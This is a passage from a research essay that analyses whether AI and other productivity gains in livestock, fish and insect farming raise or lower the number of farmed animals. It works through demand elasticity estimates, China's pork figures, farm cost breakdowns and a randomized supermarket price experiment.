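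Economists spent years trying to separate these causes, and much of the argument was about the mid-1970s, when beef consumption began to fall. Moschini and Meilke (1989), in *Modeling the Pattern of Structural Change in U.S. Meat Demand*, fitted a model that allowed demand to shift gradually, and found that it had moved away from beef and towards chicken and fish, probably quickly. *Effects of health information and generic advertising on U.S. meat demand* concluded that health information was the main cause, and that a 1% change in it generally moved consumption more than a 1% change in relative prices. However, the paper describes the variable as "health information or trend", and a variable that rises steadily could also reflect anything else that rose steadily, such as the number of fast-food restaurants.

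Other economists thought prices were enough to explain the shift in demand. In *Accounting for Changes in Tastes*, Chalfant and Alston (1988) found that people with fixed tastes could have made the purchases that Americans and Australians actually made, given prices and total spending. A change in tastes therefore isn't needed to explain the data, though tastes may still have changed. Wohlgenant, in *Estimating Cross Elasticities of Demand for Beef*, also attributed the shift in beef demand to relative prices, especially the price of poultry.

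The most useful study for this question is Eales and Unnevehr's *Simultaneity and Structural Change in US Meat Demand* (1992). Most earlier models took meat prices as given and estimated how much people bought. But ranchers need two to four years to produce more beef, so in any one year the amount of beef largely determines its price. Ranchers sold off their herds in the 1970s because feed had become expensive, and a model that ignored supply could make the result look like a change in taste. Eales and Unnevehr had found a shift in demand in their own earlier work. When they added corn prices, meatpacking wages, the feed conversion ratio of broilers and other influences on supply, the apparent shift in the mid-1970s was no longer statistically significant, although one of their two models still showed gradual trends in demand.

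### What cheaper chicken can explain

Eales and Unnevehr estimate the own-price elasticity of chicken at −0.16 to −0.23. If that is right, the two-thirds fall in price between 1955 and 1987 would have raised consumption per person by at most about 30%. Real income roughly doubled, which would add another 60%, using the higher of their estimates for how chicken purchases rise with total spending (0.69). Together these changes would double consumption. Total chicken consumption tripled, so a good part of the growth would have to come from other causes.

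The elasticity matters even more for the question of whether productivity raised or lowered the number of chickens. Between 1955 and 1987, the real price fell to a third, the time on the farm per kilogram halved, and the average bird became 40% heavier. Suppose productivity caused the whole fall in price. Putting these changes into the formula, with everything else held fixed, gives its effect on numbers:

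| Size of own-price elasticity | Chicken eaten | Birds alive | Birds killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | +29% | −36% | −8% |
| 0.7 | +116% | +8% | +54% |
| 1.0 | +200% | +50% | +114% |

Productivity gains raised the number of chickens killed if the elasticity was above about 0.3, and the number alive at any time if it was above about 0.63. If the highest of Eales and Unnevehr's estimates is right, productivity gains lowered both numbers, and chicken numbers grew for other reasons.

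Their estimate comes from year-to-year changes, however, and the response over decades was probably larger. When feed prices soared in 1973, the real price of chicken rose by 34% and people ate only 3% less of it. But a restaurant chain doesn't redesign its menu because of one bad year. Companies develop products like nuggets, and families get used to eating chicken several times a week, only after a long period of low prices. Some of what economists count as a change in tastes may therefore have been a delayed effect of price. People also seem to have responded more strongly when chicken was still a small part of their diet. The real price fell by about a third from 1955 to 1962 and again from 1977 to 1987, but consumption of young chicken rose by 87% in the first period and 48% in the second.

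We can't tell from the US record which row of the table is right. Prices fell, incomes rose, health advice spread and new products appeared over the same decades, all pushing in the same direction, and we can't observe what would have happened if chicken had stayed expensive. We also can't tell how much of the fall in prices came from breeding and how much from bigger barns and faster slaughter lines. That matters because AI might speed up one much more than the other.

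### China

A natural guess is that efficiency lowers animal numbers in rich countries, where people already eat about as much meat as they want, and raises them in poorer countries, where many people would eat more if it cost less. The Breakthrough Institute notes that meat consumption per person has levelled off in Europe and North America and is rising strongly in most other regions. Poorer countries therefore matter more. The US now accounts for about 12% of the chickens killed worldwide. In 1961, the first year of FAO's slaughter data, about 6.6 billion chickens were killed worldwide. Since then, the number killed each year has risen about fourfold in the US and about sixteenfold elsewhere.

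China is the largest case. It produces about a quarter of the world's meat, and its farms intensified quickly from the 1990s, partly because the government paid small farmers to move their animals into concentrated zones outside towns. The figures for pigs, from China's National Bureau of Statistics, go back to the start of the market reforms:

| China | 1978 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pork produced | about 8 million tonnes | 57 million tonnes | × 7 |
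| Pigs killed | 161 million | 703 million | × 4.4 |
| Pigs alive at the end of the year | 301 million | 427 million | × 1.4 |
| People | 963 million | 1,408 million | × 1.5 |

The number of pigs killed more than quadrupled, but the number alive at any one time grew no faster than the human population. Farmers killed about one pig a year for every two in the herd in 1978, and more than three for every two in 2024. Pigs also became much heavier, so annual pork production per living pig rose about fivefold.

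This is enough to test the guess, at least for the number of animals alive at any one time. Pork production rose sevenfold, and population growth explains a factor of 1.5, which leaves a factor of about five for everything else. Even if cheaper pork explained all of that, it would only just have offset the fivefold gain in pork per pig. But Chinese incomes multiplied many times over in the same period, and the end of rationing let people buy pork they had already wanted, so cheaper production must explain much less than a factor of five. Unless something else sharply reduced demand for pork, higher productivity left China with fewer live pigs than it would otherwise have had, even in a market growing about as fast as any in history.

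Productivity may, however, have increased the number of pigs slaughtered. The meat from each pig rose only about 1.65-fold, so productivity increased slaughter if cheaper pork raised consumption by more than 65%. We can't tell from these totals whether it did, because incomes rose so much at the same time.

Chicken farming in China and livestock farming in other middle-income countries may not fit the same pattern. In India, where many people avoid beef and pork, poultry consumption has risen considerably. Some countries have the demand but lack the technology. In the Horn of Africa, herders short of land are switching from cattle to pigs, but their output per animal remains very low because they lack modern feed and veterinary care. If AI made good feeding and disease control cheap in such places, each animal could yield far more, but the number of animals might still grow as farming became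 profitable.

### Fish farming

Aquaculture grew even faster than Chinese pork, and there is less evidence that it saved animals. The number of farmed fish killed has grown faster than their total weight since 1990, because the average fish got smaller. China produces more than half of the world's farmed fish and shellfish.

The average may have fallen because farms producing small species grew faster than farms producing large ones, rather than because farmers bred smaller fish. Nobody has a long data series on the number of fish alive on farms, so the calculation for chickens and pigs can't be repeated for fish. Fish farming also grew for different reasons than farming on land. The world's wild catch stopped growing around 1990, so people who wanted more fish had to get it from farms. Hatcheries and manufactured feed made that possible. They created most of the industry rather than improving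 an old one, so for the most part there was no existing farmed population for higher yields to reduce.

### Rich countries and exports

The evidence for the guess is better in rich countries but has an important gap. US beef after 1976 fits the guess well, and so does milk until the dairy herd started growing again. Chicken has come close to fitting it since 2008, with much more meat from only slightly more birds.

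But American farmers also sell abroad. US exports of poultry parts grew from less than $50 million in 1975 to almost $2 billion in 2000, according to USDA. Americans prefer breast meat, so companies sold the leg quarters to Russia and Asia, where many people prefer dark meat. These sales made each bird worth more, which encouraged farmers to raise more birds and made breast meat cheaper for Americans. In a country that exports meat, animal numbers can therefore keep rising long after demand at home has stopped growing.

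## How far AI could cut the cost of raising animals

In 2021, Dutch farmers spent 92.4 euro cents to raise a kilogram of live chicken. Most of that went on feed and very little on labour.

| Cost | Cents per kg | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | 56.5 | 61% |
| Day-old chicks | 13.7 | 15% |
| Other variable costs, such as energy and litter | 8.4 | 9% |
| Housing | 8.2 | 9% |
| Labour | 4.1 | 4% |
| General costs | 1.5 | 2% |

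Feed is the main cost elsewhere too. *Costs and implications of the European Chicken Commitment in the EU* (2024), by the European poultry industry's trade association AVEC, puts feed at €1.67 of the €2.74 it costs to raise a standard broiler. AHDB, which tracks British farm costs, reports in *Q2 2025 Pork cost of production* (2025) that feed made up 61% of the cost of producing British pigs in mid-2025. *Pig Outlook 2025*, by Ireland's farm research agency Teagasc, puts the share at 70% for Irish pigs. The share is closer to half for salmon and milk. Dairy farmers spend relatively more on labour, and salmon farmers lose more to disease.

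If robots did every job on the Dutch chicken farm for free, the farm-gate price of its chicken would fall by about 4%. Labour is a larger share of the cost of raising pigs. AHDB's *Great Britain tops feed costs* lists labour costs in 2024 ranging from 0.05 in Santa Catarina, Brazil, to 0.22 in Finland. AHDB labels these figures as pence, but they make sense only as pounds per kilogram of pork. If Finnish pork costs about as much to produce as British pork, roughly £2 a kilogram, free labour would cut its production cost by about a tenth. Feed prices can change costs by nearly that much in a year. Irish farmers spent 155 cents on feed per kilogram of pork in 2023 and 134 cents in 2024, according to Teagasc.

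Preventing deaths saves money because a farmer who loses an animal has already paid for it and for what it ate. Suppose a share d of animals die before slaughter, each after using up a fraction k of the cost of a full-grown one. Ending all deaths would then cut the cost per animal sold by

kd / (1 − d + kd)

About 5% of broilers die early. With k at 0.5, preventing all of those deaths would cut a farmer's costs by less than 3%. About 15% of Norway's farmed salmon die at sea each year, and the same formula gives a saving of 8%. In a 2024 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Lewis Bollard on the 7 most promising ways to end factory farming*, Bollard, who then directed Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme, said that more than half the fish die in some kinds of fish farming. If half die midway through being raised (k = 0.5), preventing those deaths would cut costs by a third. If they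 die as tiny juveniles (k = 0.05), it would cut costs by only 5%. In both cases, the farm could start with half as many fish for the same sales.

Under generous assumptions for broilers (free labour, no deaths and 10% less feed per kilogram), farm costs would fall by about 13%. If farm costs are 40% of the shop price and shoppers get the whole saving, chicken would become about 5% cheaper. At the elasticity of 0.7 used earlier, people would buy nearly 4% more, which means about 3 billion more birds a year. That is about a fifth of the increase the OECD's figures imply by 2035 anyway. So today's farm software could modestly increase the number of chickens.

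### Sensors and sick animals

Precision livestock farming continuously measures things such as how much a cow moves and chews, how well her milk conducts electricity, or what a barn of pigs sounds like. A model learns how these readings change before an illness and alerts the farmer when it finds the same pattern. According to Farmers Guardian's *Artificial intelligence in farming*, models from DeLaval, a milking equipment company, can detect mastitis (an udder infection) and ketosis (a metabolic disorder common after calving) earlier than traditional methods. Earlier treatment should mean less lost milk and fewer cows culled young, so part of the gain comes from needing fewer animals to produce the same amount of milk.

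False alarms reduce this benefit, though. Suppose one cow in a herd of 1,000 develops mastitis on a given day, and the system catches 80% of cases but wrongly flags 1% of healthy cows. The farmer gets about eleven alerts that day, and ten of them are false. In *Leading the Herd*, Windemuller, a farmer who visited fifteen countries to see how people use AI with livestock, reports a widening divide between farms that only collect data and farms that act on it. False alarms may contribute to this divide, which Windemuller calls the "AI Yield Gap".

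Pig farmers can buy a device called Smartguard, which detects when a sow is about to lie on her piglets and prompts her to move. If more piglets survive, farmers need fewer sows for the same amount of pork. But this can only slightly reduce the number of pigs. AHDB's *2024 pig cost of production in selected countries* reports 26.8 pigs finished per sow a year on British indoor farms and 29.2 in the EU. If British farms closed that gap, they would need about three fewer sows for every 1,000 pigs sold. Since a meat pig lives for about six months, Britain's indoor farms would have roughly 0.6% fewer pigs alive at any time.

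Chickens sometimes panic and pile on top of one another, which kills the birds underneath. Bollard points out in the interview that a person is almost never in the barn to stop this, while a camera could watch all the time. Bird flu losses are harder to prevent because, although cameras and microphones might detect the first sick bird, standard practice is to kill the whole flock once an outbreak appears. Li adds that the US government had paid egg and poultry companies over $1 billion in two years for bird flu losses, which leaves them less reason to pay for early warning. Detection would help more if it came early enough to protect nearby farms.

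### Feeding

Feed costs so much that the obvious way to save money is to waste less of it. On fish farms, cameras detect uneaten pellets sinking through the water, and software slows the feeder when there are too many.

Better feeding can also raise dairy cows' yields. *Beyond the Hardware*, from the dairy trade magazine The Bullvine, says that farms cutting feed waste by 10% save about $200 per cow a year and get over 300 extra pounds of milk from each. A trade magazine's round numbers deserve some doubt, but even at face value they are modest. An extra 300 pounds is a little over 1% of an average American cow's annual yield, so producing the same amount of milk would take about 1% fewer cows.

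IBM's Pig Scale helps farmers choose the weight at which to send pigs to slaughter. Farmers need fewer pigs to produce the same amount of pork if the tool leads them to slaughter pigs at heavier weights, and more if it leads them to slaughter pigs earlier.

The largest reported effect is in shrimp farming. Bollard wrote in an Open Philanthropy newsletter that Microsoft's Smartfarm helped a producer raise output per acre by 50%, and he presumed that the producer had crowded the shrimp more closely. If so, the number of shrimp rose with output. The gain could also have come from better survival or faster growth, which would have required fewer shrimp per kilogram, and the 50% figure doesn't show which happened. Either way, getting more from each pond eases the shortage of good sites.

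### Robots in barns and slaughterhouses

Milking robots are the most familiar farm robots. A cow walks in when she likes and an arm finds her teats with a camera or laser, so nobody has to be there at dawn to milk her. The farmer mostly saves labour, although cows that come in more than twice a day often give more milk too. Windemuller also saw drones mustering cattle in Australia and AI monitoring milking parlours in Texas.

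Labour's share of costs understates what robots could do where farmers can't find workers. Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *AI and precision technology gain momentum on U.S. dairy farms* (2026) gives labour shortages as a main reason American dairy farmers are buying this technology. If a farmer wants to add 500 cows but can't find anyone to milk them, robots let the herd grow even if they cost as much as workers would.

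Slaughterhouses are harder to automate than barns because every carcass is a slightly different shape. Machines kill, pluck and gut chickens at great speed, but people still do much of the cutting and deboning. Cameras that measure each carcass and robots that adjust their cuts could change that, and the savings could be much larger than those on the farm. Suppose farm costs are 40% of the price of chicken, and labour makes up half of everything that happens afterwards. Free labour from the slaughterhouse to the shop would lower the price by 30%. Free labour on the farm itself would lower it by less than 2%. Both are cost-saving gains. (A machine that cuts more meat from each carcass would save animals, but only a little, because people already sell most of what is there.)

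### Breeding

The largest animal-saving gains in the American record came from breeding, so it matters a lot whether AI can speed it up. A textbook formula gives the improvement in a trait per year:

R = i × r × σ / L

Here i measures how selective the breeder is, r is how accurately the breeder can identify the animals with the best genes, σ is how much animals differ genetically in the trait, and L is the length of a generation in years.

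In genomic selection, a laboratory reads thousands of DNA markers from a young animal, and a statistical model trained on earlier animals predicts how good its offspring will be. Breeders no longer have to wait years to see how much milk a bull's daughters give, so the generation interval (L) falls sharply. After American dairy breeders adopted the method in 2009, yearly genetic gain in milk traits rose by roughly 50–100%. Chickens already have short generations, so the method helps them mainly by making selection more accurate (raising r).

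AI could raise r further, mostly by collecting far more data for the prediction model. Cameras, for example, can record how each bird walks, eats and grows. But r can't go above 1. If breeders already manage 0.6 for some trait, even perfect prediction would speed up progress by only two thirds. Going further would take shorter generations or new genetic variation, for example from gene editing. In 2025, US regulators approved a pig whose edited genes make it resistant to PRRS, a virus that costs pig farmers a great deal.

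In the US, the time a broiler spends on the farm per kilogram of weight fell by about 1.5% a year between 1950 and 2024. If AI doubled that rate for ten years, chickens would need about 14% less time per kilogram than on the old trend. If sales stayed the same, that would reduce the number of chickens alive at any one time by much more than sensors could. Bollard says in the interview that two companies supply broiler genetics to almost every country, so farmers in India and Iowa raise the same birds. A faster-growing breed would therefore reach most of the world's large chicken farms within a few years, while companies have to sell sensors to one farm at a time.

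### Cheaper crops and additives

A 20% fall in the price of farmers' usual feed would also lower the cost of raising the Dutch chicken by 12%, nearly three times the saving from free labour.

Crop breeders use the same kind of genomic prediction as cattle breeders. Machines in the field can also reduce the use of inputs. Farmers Guardian describes Robocrop, a system that combines colour, infrared and depth images to tell weeds from crops. Some savings could also come from the feed mill. Enzymes help animals digest grain, and amino acids made by microbes let farmers use less soybean meal. AI that designs proteins could produce better enzymes and more productive microbes.

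Most of these gains cut costs without reducing the number of animals needed for the same output, so they would tend to raise livestock numbers, as higher crop yields did in the GLOBIOM model. An additive that also makes animals grow faster would tend to lower them.

### Who is buying it

Adoption is patchy, and the figures for it are poor. Li cites a USDA report that 27% of American farmers used some kind of precision agriculture in 2023, but that figure covers crops as well as livestock. DeLaval, which sells dairy technology, estimates AI's share of mature dairy markets at 20–25%. Fortune (2026) cites a Bank of America report that over half of the world's farmers had adopted precision or AI tools by 2024 or were willing to, but that figure doesn't show how many actually used them.

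Cost is the main barrier. In early 2025, British pig farmers made about £1 per pig, or 1p per kilogram on costs of 203p, according to AHDB's *Q1 2025 Pork cost of production* (2025). American pig farmers lost $31.57 per pig in 2023, according to Li. The British margin leaves little money for cameras, but a tool that saved 1% of costs, after paying for itself, would triple it. A saving that small can easily go unnoticed when feed prices change, though. In the next quarter, lower feed costs alone cut the cost of production by about 7p per kilogram.

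Farms' desire for secrecy is another obstacle. In a poll of Midwestern farmers that Li cites, data privacy was the second-biggest worry about this technology, after cost. Large farms have the most to gain from automated monitoring, but they are also the usual targets of undercover investigations, and six states have passed laws since 2011 against recording on farms. Some buyers, however, want more monitoring, and Walmart requires video monitoring on the sow farms of its fresh pork suppliers. Many farms also lack basic equipment, as only 69% of American farmers own a computer and 85% have internet access.

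Cows are still the easier market for sensors. An American dairy cow gives roughly $5,000 worth of milk a year, so a collar that raises that by 2% earns about $100. Saving 2% on a broiler that costs €2.74 to raise is worth about five cents. But chickens can share sensors. In a barn that raises six flocks of 30,000 birds a year, the same 2% comes to about €10,000, which could pay for a few cameras and microphones. Sensors for chickens lag partly because a camera struggles to follow one bird in a crowd. As image recognition improves, the advantage of cows should shrink.

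One forecast in Li's 2024 account has already proved wrong. A panel of investors at the conference she attended expected no new animal-technology company worth $1 billion until at least 2030, but Fortune reports that Halter raised $220 million at a valuation of $2 billion in March 2026. Halter makes collars that steer cattle with sound and vibration, so farmers can move a herd without fences or dogs. Its success still fits Li's broader point, since its customers keep cattle.

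A technology can also be on sale for decades before farmers have a reason to buy it. Companies have sold sexed semen since the 1990s, and it lets dairy farmers avoid unwanted male calves. Li's source in the industry says British sales rose sharply only after a certification scheme, in 2021, stopped farmers from routinely killing those calves.

### The American subsidy

Congress may soon make the equipment cheaper for farmers. On April 30, 2026, the House passed a farm bill, 224 to 200, that would let the Environmental Quality Incentives Program pay up to 90% of the cost of precision agriculture. The program shares the cost of conservation work on farms and usually pays at most 75%. For a $100,000 system, the farmer's share could fall from $25,000 to $10,000.

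Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill* (2026) reports that the program must spend half of its money on livestock, and that both versions of the bill keep that rule. No participant could receive more than $450,000 over five years. The bill would also take about $1 billion out of the program over a decade to pay for other conservation work, so a more generous rate would come out of a smaller budget. The bill defines precision agriculture by its efficient use of inputs and ties the payments to conservation, so a system that tracks manure or water would qualify more easily than one that only makes chickens grow faster.

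The House Agriculture Committee (2026) lists the 90% payment among the bill's improvements, but the Senate committee's version has no such payment. On December 6, leaders of both committees released an agreed text, which had to pass with a funding package due by December 11, according to *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* (Cameron, 2026). The contents of that text (Senate Agriculture Committee, *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026*, 2026) include a section on precision agriculture in a conservation loan programme. Loans would help with the upfront cost, but farmers have to repay them, so they are worth much less than a 90% grant.

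Even the full subsidy would only make the gains come sooner, and for chickens those gains are small. It could matter more for dairy farms, which can already buy worthwhile products.

### How far can an animal's body go?

Bollard's two statements on this seem to conflict. In 2023 he wrote that AI could make factory farming only so much more efficient, because "the animals involved will always constrain things." In the 2024 interview he warned that AI could remove that constraint by modelling every possibility and finding ways to push animals further while they "still stay alive." Rodriguez suggested that breeders might create a much fatter chicken that develops heart disease at 30 days, which wouldn't matter to a farmer who slaughters it at 28 days. Bollard agreed that this was what he meant.

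Both positions can be right because they concern different limits. One is the point at which an animal's body breaks down. Fast-growing broilers have weak legs and strained hearts, and breeders already balance growth against survival. AI could raise this limit by finding combinations of genes, feed and slaughter age that people would miss.

The other limit, which AI can't change, is the energy a chicken needs to grow. A kilogram of broiler contains about 2,300 kilocalories in its protein and fat, and the bird can use about 3,100 kilocalories from a kilogram of feed. So even a chicken that spent no energy on breathing, moving or keeping warm would need about 0.75 kg of feed to gain a kilogram. Modern European broilers need around 1.6 kg. Reducing that to 0.75 kg would cut farm costs by only about a third, and because no real chicken could grow on so little feed, actual savings would have to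 be a good deal smaller.

Under the European Chicken Commitment, food companies promise to buy chickens from slower-growing breeds raised with more space. AVEC estimates that meeting the commitment raises the cost per bird by 21.9%. AVEC's members have an interest in a high number, but this one is probably about right, since the Dutch figures are 17–22%. Today's faster-growing breeds and more crowded barns therefore make a bird about 18% cheaper than one raised to the commitment. If AI made a further saving of that size through even faster growth and less space, it would save more than eliminating labour costs, preventing all deaths and using 10% less feed combined.

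Such a step might well reduce the number of chickens alive if the birds grew faster. But each would probably have a worse life, so fewer chickens wouldn't mean less suffering.

### When labour is nearly free

Transformative AI would reduce more than the 4% spent on labour, because most of a farm's bills pay for other people's work, such as growing the feed, running the hatchery, building the barn and making the tractors. If robots did all of that work, and also built more robots and cheap power plants, nearly every cost in the Dutch table would shrink.

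Some people doubt that AI would affect farming this quickly. They argue that better software helps farming less than almost any other industry because the work is mostly physical. That seems right until robots become cheap, which could take years longer. Today's barriers to adoption might not slow the change much then, because a new company could build farms around robots from the start and undersell existing ones.

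Land would be the main cost left. It makes up roughly a fifth of the cost of growing American maize. If everything except land became free and rents stayed the same, raising a kilogram of chicken would cost about a seventh of what it does now. But rents would rise, because cheap meat would increase demand for cropland, and solar farms and data centres would compete for some of the same land. If rents tripled, the cost would be about 40% of today's.

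In Hertel's model, this would slow the growth in animals. The supply elasticity is at least 3 when land is a tenth of costs, but that minimum falls to about 0.3 when land is nearly the whole cost. At that minimum, and with a demand elasticity of 0.7, each further small cut in costs would raise output only 30% as much as it would with unlimited land. AI could loosen this limit by raising crop yields or by helping to produce feed from microbes grown in tanks on hydrogen or natural gas. Animals would still turn most of that feed into heat and manure, a loss that people could avoid by eating food made directly from the microbes.

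### New species

AI could also make it profitable to farm animals that hardly anyone farms now. Because so few of these animals are farmed, higher yields could not reduce their numbers much, as was the case when fish farming began to grow. Some of them could replace other farmed animals, but farming them would mostly add to the total.

Octopus farming is a small example of an industry that AI might speed up. Nueva Pescanova, a Spanish seafood company, planned a farm in the Canary Islands to produce 3,000 tonnes a year, or about a million animals. Octopuses are hard to farm because most of their tiny larvae die in captivity, the adults sometimes eat each other, and they need a diet rich in animal protein. An AI-run laboratory could test thousands of larval diets and tank conditions at once, which might solve in a few years the kind of problems that took salmon farmers decades. Laws could still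 prevent octopus farming, which Washington State and California both banned in 2024.

Insects matter far more for the number of farmed animals. Most insect companies want to sell feed for fish, chickens and pets, and they struggle because their meal costs several times as much as soybean meal. Ÿnsect, a French company that had raised about $600 million, went into liquidation in December 2025. Insect farming depends on heating, machinery and the handling of huge numbers of trays, and robots and cheap energy could make all of these much less expensive.

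A black soldier fly larva weighs about a fifth of a gram at harvest, and making a kilogram of dried meal takes about three kilograms of live larvae. A million tonnes of meal a year would be less than a thousandth of the world's manufactured animal feed. Producing it would take around 15 trillion larvae, more than ten times the number of insects that people farm today.

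## How much more people buy when food is cheaper and incomes are higher

The examples so far have mostly assumed that a 10% cut in the price of meat raises sales by about 7%, which is close to economists' usual estimates. But when an American supermarket chain set prices at random, its shoppers responded only about half as strongly. Economists also estimate how much more people buy when they get richer, but these estimates give absurd answers for income increases as large as AI might bring.

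### The usual estimates for price

*Meat Meets Meta* (Gallet, 2010), a statistical summary of earlier studies, estimates the own-price elasticity at −0.85 for meat overall, −0.99 for beef, −0.91 for pork and −0.78 for poultry. *The Impact of Food Prices on Consumption* (Andreyeva, Long and Brownell, 2010), a review of 160 studies of American demand, found average elasticities between −0.7 and −0.8 for meats but only −0.27 for eggs, the smallest in magnitude of any food.

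The largest summary is newer. Roche, Comstock and Ecker (2025), in *The Future of Food Demand*, a paper from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), collected more than 13,000 price and income elasticities from 215 studies in 57 countries. They fitted a model that allows for differences in method, and used it to predict average elasticities for each region. These are the results for animal foods as a group, which includes meat, fish, milk and eggs:

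| Region | Own-price elasticity | Income elasticity, 2021 | Income elasticity, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | −0.93 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| Americas | −1.16 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Asia and Oceania | −0.44 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Europe | −1.17 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| World | −0.69 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The differences in price response between regions may not be real, since none of them is statistically significant. The standard error of the world figure is 0.77, which is larger than the figure itself, mostly because estimates vary widely between studies. A rough calculation from the paper's variance figures puts the uncertainty in the average at only about 0.1.

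Worldwide, demand for a single animal product responds more strongly to price than demand for animal foods as a whole, because shoppers can switch between products. Estimated price elasticities are −0.90 for chicken, −0.97 for pork, −0.89 for beef and lamb, and −0.72 for eggs (Roche et al.). AI would probably make most animal foods cheaper at once, so the smaller elasticity for animal foods as a whole is the better guide to total consumption.

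The European and American estimates are above 1 in size. At that level, even getting more food from each animal would raise the number of animals, provided the whole saving reached the shop price. This is what the 20% price cut from the earlier examples does to animal numbers at different elasticities:

| Own-price elasticity | Saving from labour | Saving from 25% more meat per animal |
|---|---|---|
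| −0.34 (supermarket experiment, described below) | +8% | −14% |
| −0.44 (Asia and Oceania) | +10% | −12% |
| −0.69 (world) | +17% | −7% |
| −0.90 (chicken alone, world) | +22% | −2% |
| −1.17 (Europe) | +30% | +4% |

### Why the usual estimates may be too high

Averaging thousands of studies doesn't remove an error that most of them share, and one such error is likely because shops sometimes cut prices when people would buy more anyway. *U.S. meat demand elasticity estimates* (Luke, Tonsor and Schroeder, 2026) shows, using a decade of checkout records, that US pork prices drop sharply around Easter and Christmas. Families buy ham for those holidays anyway, and shops promote it then. Simply comparing prices with sales would overstate the discount's effect by including purchases that the holiday caused.

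Elasticity estimates also depend on the data. Luke and colleagues estimated demand for beef, chicken and pork twice, once from government statistics and once from checkout records. The checkout records gave larger elasticities, perhaps partly because they count the extra meat people buy on promotion.

Economists can correct for the effect of demand on prices, for example by using only price changes that come from a change in costs. Only 13% of the price elasticities in the IFPRI collection include such a correction. Those average −1.05, compared with −0.83 for the rest. The corrected estimates therefore show shoppers as more sensitive to price, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the ham example.

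Researchers can also reach different answers from the same data. In Datta's *How Researcher Analytical Choices Impact Price Elasticity Estimates*, 156 teams each estimated brand price elasticities for 68 meat substitutes from one dataset, and their results varied considerably.

### A supermarket that set prices at random

The best way to find out how shoppers respond to prices is to change the prices at random. *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, 2024) describes an experiment with a grocery chain in the American Midwest that did this for 35 weeks, starting in July 2019. In 82 test shops, the chain regularly multiplied the prices of 409 products by random numbers between about 0.8 and 1.2, setting 389,890 random prices in all. Another 34 shops set prices as usual.

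Bray and colleagues then estimated the elasticity of each product and took the average:

| | Before the experiment | During the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 82 test shops | −2.05 | −0.34 |
| 34 other shops | −1.63 | −1.97 |

A likely explanation for the difference is that ordinary price changes come with other things that raise sales. Before the experiment, 93% of price changes were temporary promotions. A shop may advertise a promoted product or move it to eye level, and may time the promotion for a week when people would buy more anyway. It's unlikely that shoppers in the test shops suddenly stopped caring about prices while those elsewhere didn't.

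Allowing for promotions closes part of the gap. Over the period of the experiment, it shrinks the estimate for the ordinary shops to −1.08, while the estimate from random prices barely changes, at −0.32, leaving a threefold difference. Bray and colleagues tried many of the standard corrections, including prices in the chain's more distant shops, the previous week's prices and changes in regular prices only. None reliably closed the gap.

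An older experiment, reported by Hoch, Drèze and Purk in 1994, gave almost the same answer. It changed prices for whole product categories and kept the new prices in place for more than forty weeks. According to Bray and colleagues, random prices gave an elasticity of −0.33 and ordinary prices gave −1.06. *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (2026) looked for similar price changes in public sales files and also found −0.33. But the same method gave −0.26 with false start dates for the price changes, so the match doesn't confirm the older result.

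Other researchers may have found weak responses and not published them. Elasticities below 1 in size conflict with the simplest theory, in which a shop would raise its price because it would earn more despite selling less. Bray and colleagues write that researchers have told them about discarding analyses with such low elasticities because they would be harder to publish. Roche and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in their collection, although correcting for it barely changed their results.

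### Does the result apply to meat?

The chain randomised prices in nine product categories. Five were butter spreads and various kinds of cheese, and the others were sweets, pasta, pasta sauce and tissues. None was meat, and most of the animal products were ones that keep for weeks.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two experts' evaluations of the paper in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*. One of the experts, Lars Roemheld, doubts the low elasticity of −0.34 because it implies that shops could make much more profit by raising prices. At that elasticity, a shop that raised its prices by 20% would sell about 7% less but take in about 12% more money. Kroger, a large chain that fits the paper's description, makes a net profit of only 2–3% of sales. Roemheld estimates that such a price rise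 would lift this to 13–15%, so it's hard to see why the chain wouldn't have done it already.

His most plausible explanation is that customers choose where to shop based on the price of their whole basket. The experiment raised some prices and lowered others, so a customer's total bill hardly changed and few people had a reason to shop elsewhere. If the chain raised all its prices, many customers would leave. Bray and colleagues themselves suggest that shops keep prices low to attract people and keep them coming back.

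That is a good reason for a shop not to rely on −0.34, but it matters much less for the number of farmed animals, which depends on how much cheese people buy in total. If AI makes cheese cheaper everywhere, nobody needs to change shops to benefit. The experiment's figure also includes some switching between brands, which doesn't add to the total, so if all cheese got cheaper, total sales could rise by even less than −0.34 implies.

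A better reason to expect a stronger response is that eating habits and restaurant menus can take years to change. Bray and colleagues found no stronger response when prices stayed nearly the same for longer, but the longest such period was twelve weeks. Some shoppers may also not have noticed the random prices, which carried no promotional signs. The experiment left out restaurants too, and the IFPRI figures suggest that demand for meals away from home responds more to price than demand for any group of groceries.

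The second evaluator, who is anonymous, argues that the two sets of estimates may describe different parts of the demand curve. People may respond strongly to a price cut when cheese is expensive and weakly when it is already cheap, so an elasticity estimated in one range of prices may not hold in another. The revised version of the paper, *Observational price variation in scanner data does not reproduce experimental price elasticities* (2024), checks this by splitting the data by price level and by the size of the price change, and the gap between the two sets of estimates remains. The Unjournal's *Can a food-demand elasticity carry the weight we put on it?*, a provisional summary of the debate, adds that the shops charged the assigned price more than 95% of the time, so pricing mistakes in the shops can't explain the gap.

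But the evaluator's broader point holds for AI. Each random change was at most about 20%, and no experiment of this kind shows what happens when prices halve. The IFPRI figures are clearly wrong for a change that large. In 2021, Europe's supply of animal foods was about 315 kg per person, including milk and food people threw away. At an elasticity of −1.17, halving the price would raise that to about 710 kg, or almost 2 kg per person per day.

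For a moderate and lasting fall in the price of all animal foods, an elasticity between −0.3 and −0.9 seems reasonable. The 0.7 used in the earlier examples is nearer the 0.9 end of that range.

### When people get richer

In the IFPRI estimates, income affects purchases more than price does in Africa, Asia and Oceania, and less in Europe and the Americas. Africa's income elasticity is 1.35, so people there buy about 14% more animal food when their incomes rise by 10%. Worldwide, income elasticity is higher for dairy (0.99) and chicken (0.96) than for beef and lamb (0.66) or pork (0.57).

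Roche and colleagues use these numbers to project demand in 2050, assuming that prices stay the same:

future demand = consumption per person now × future population × (future income / current income)^(income elasticity)

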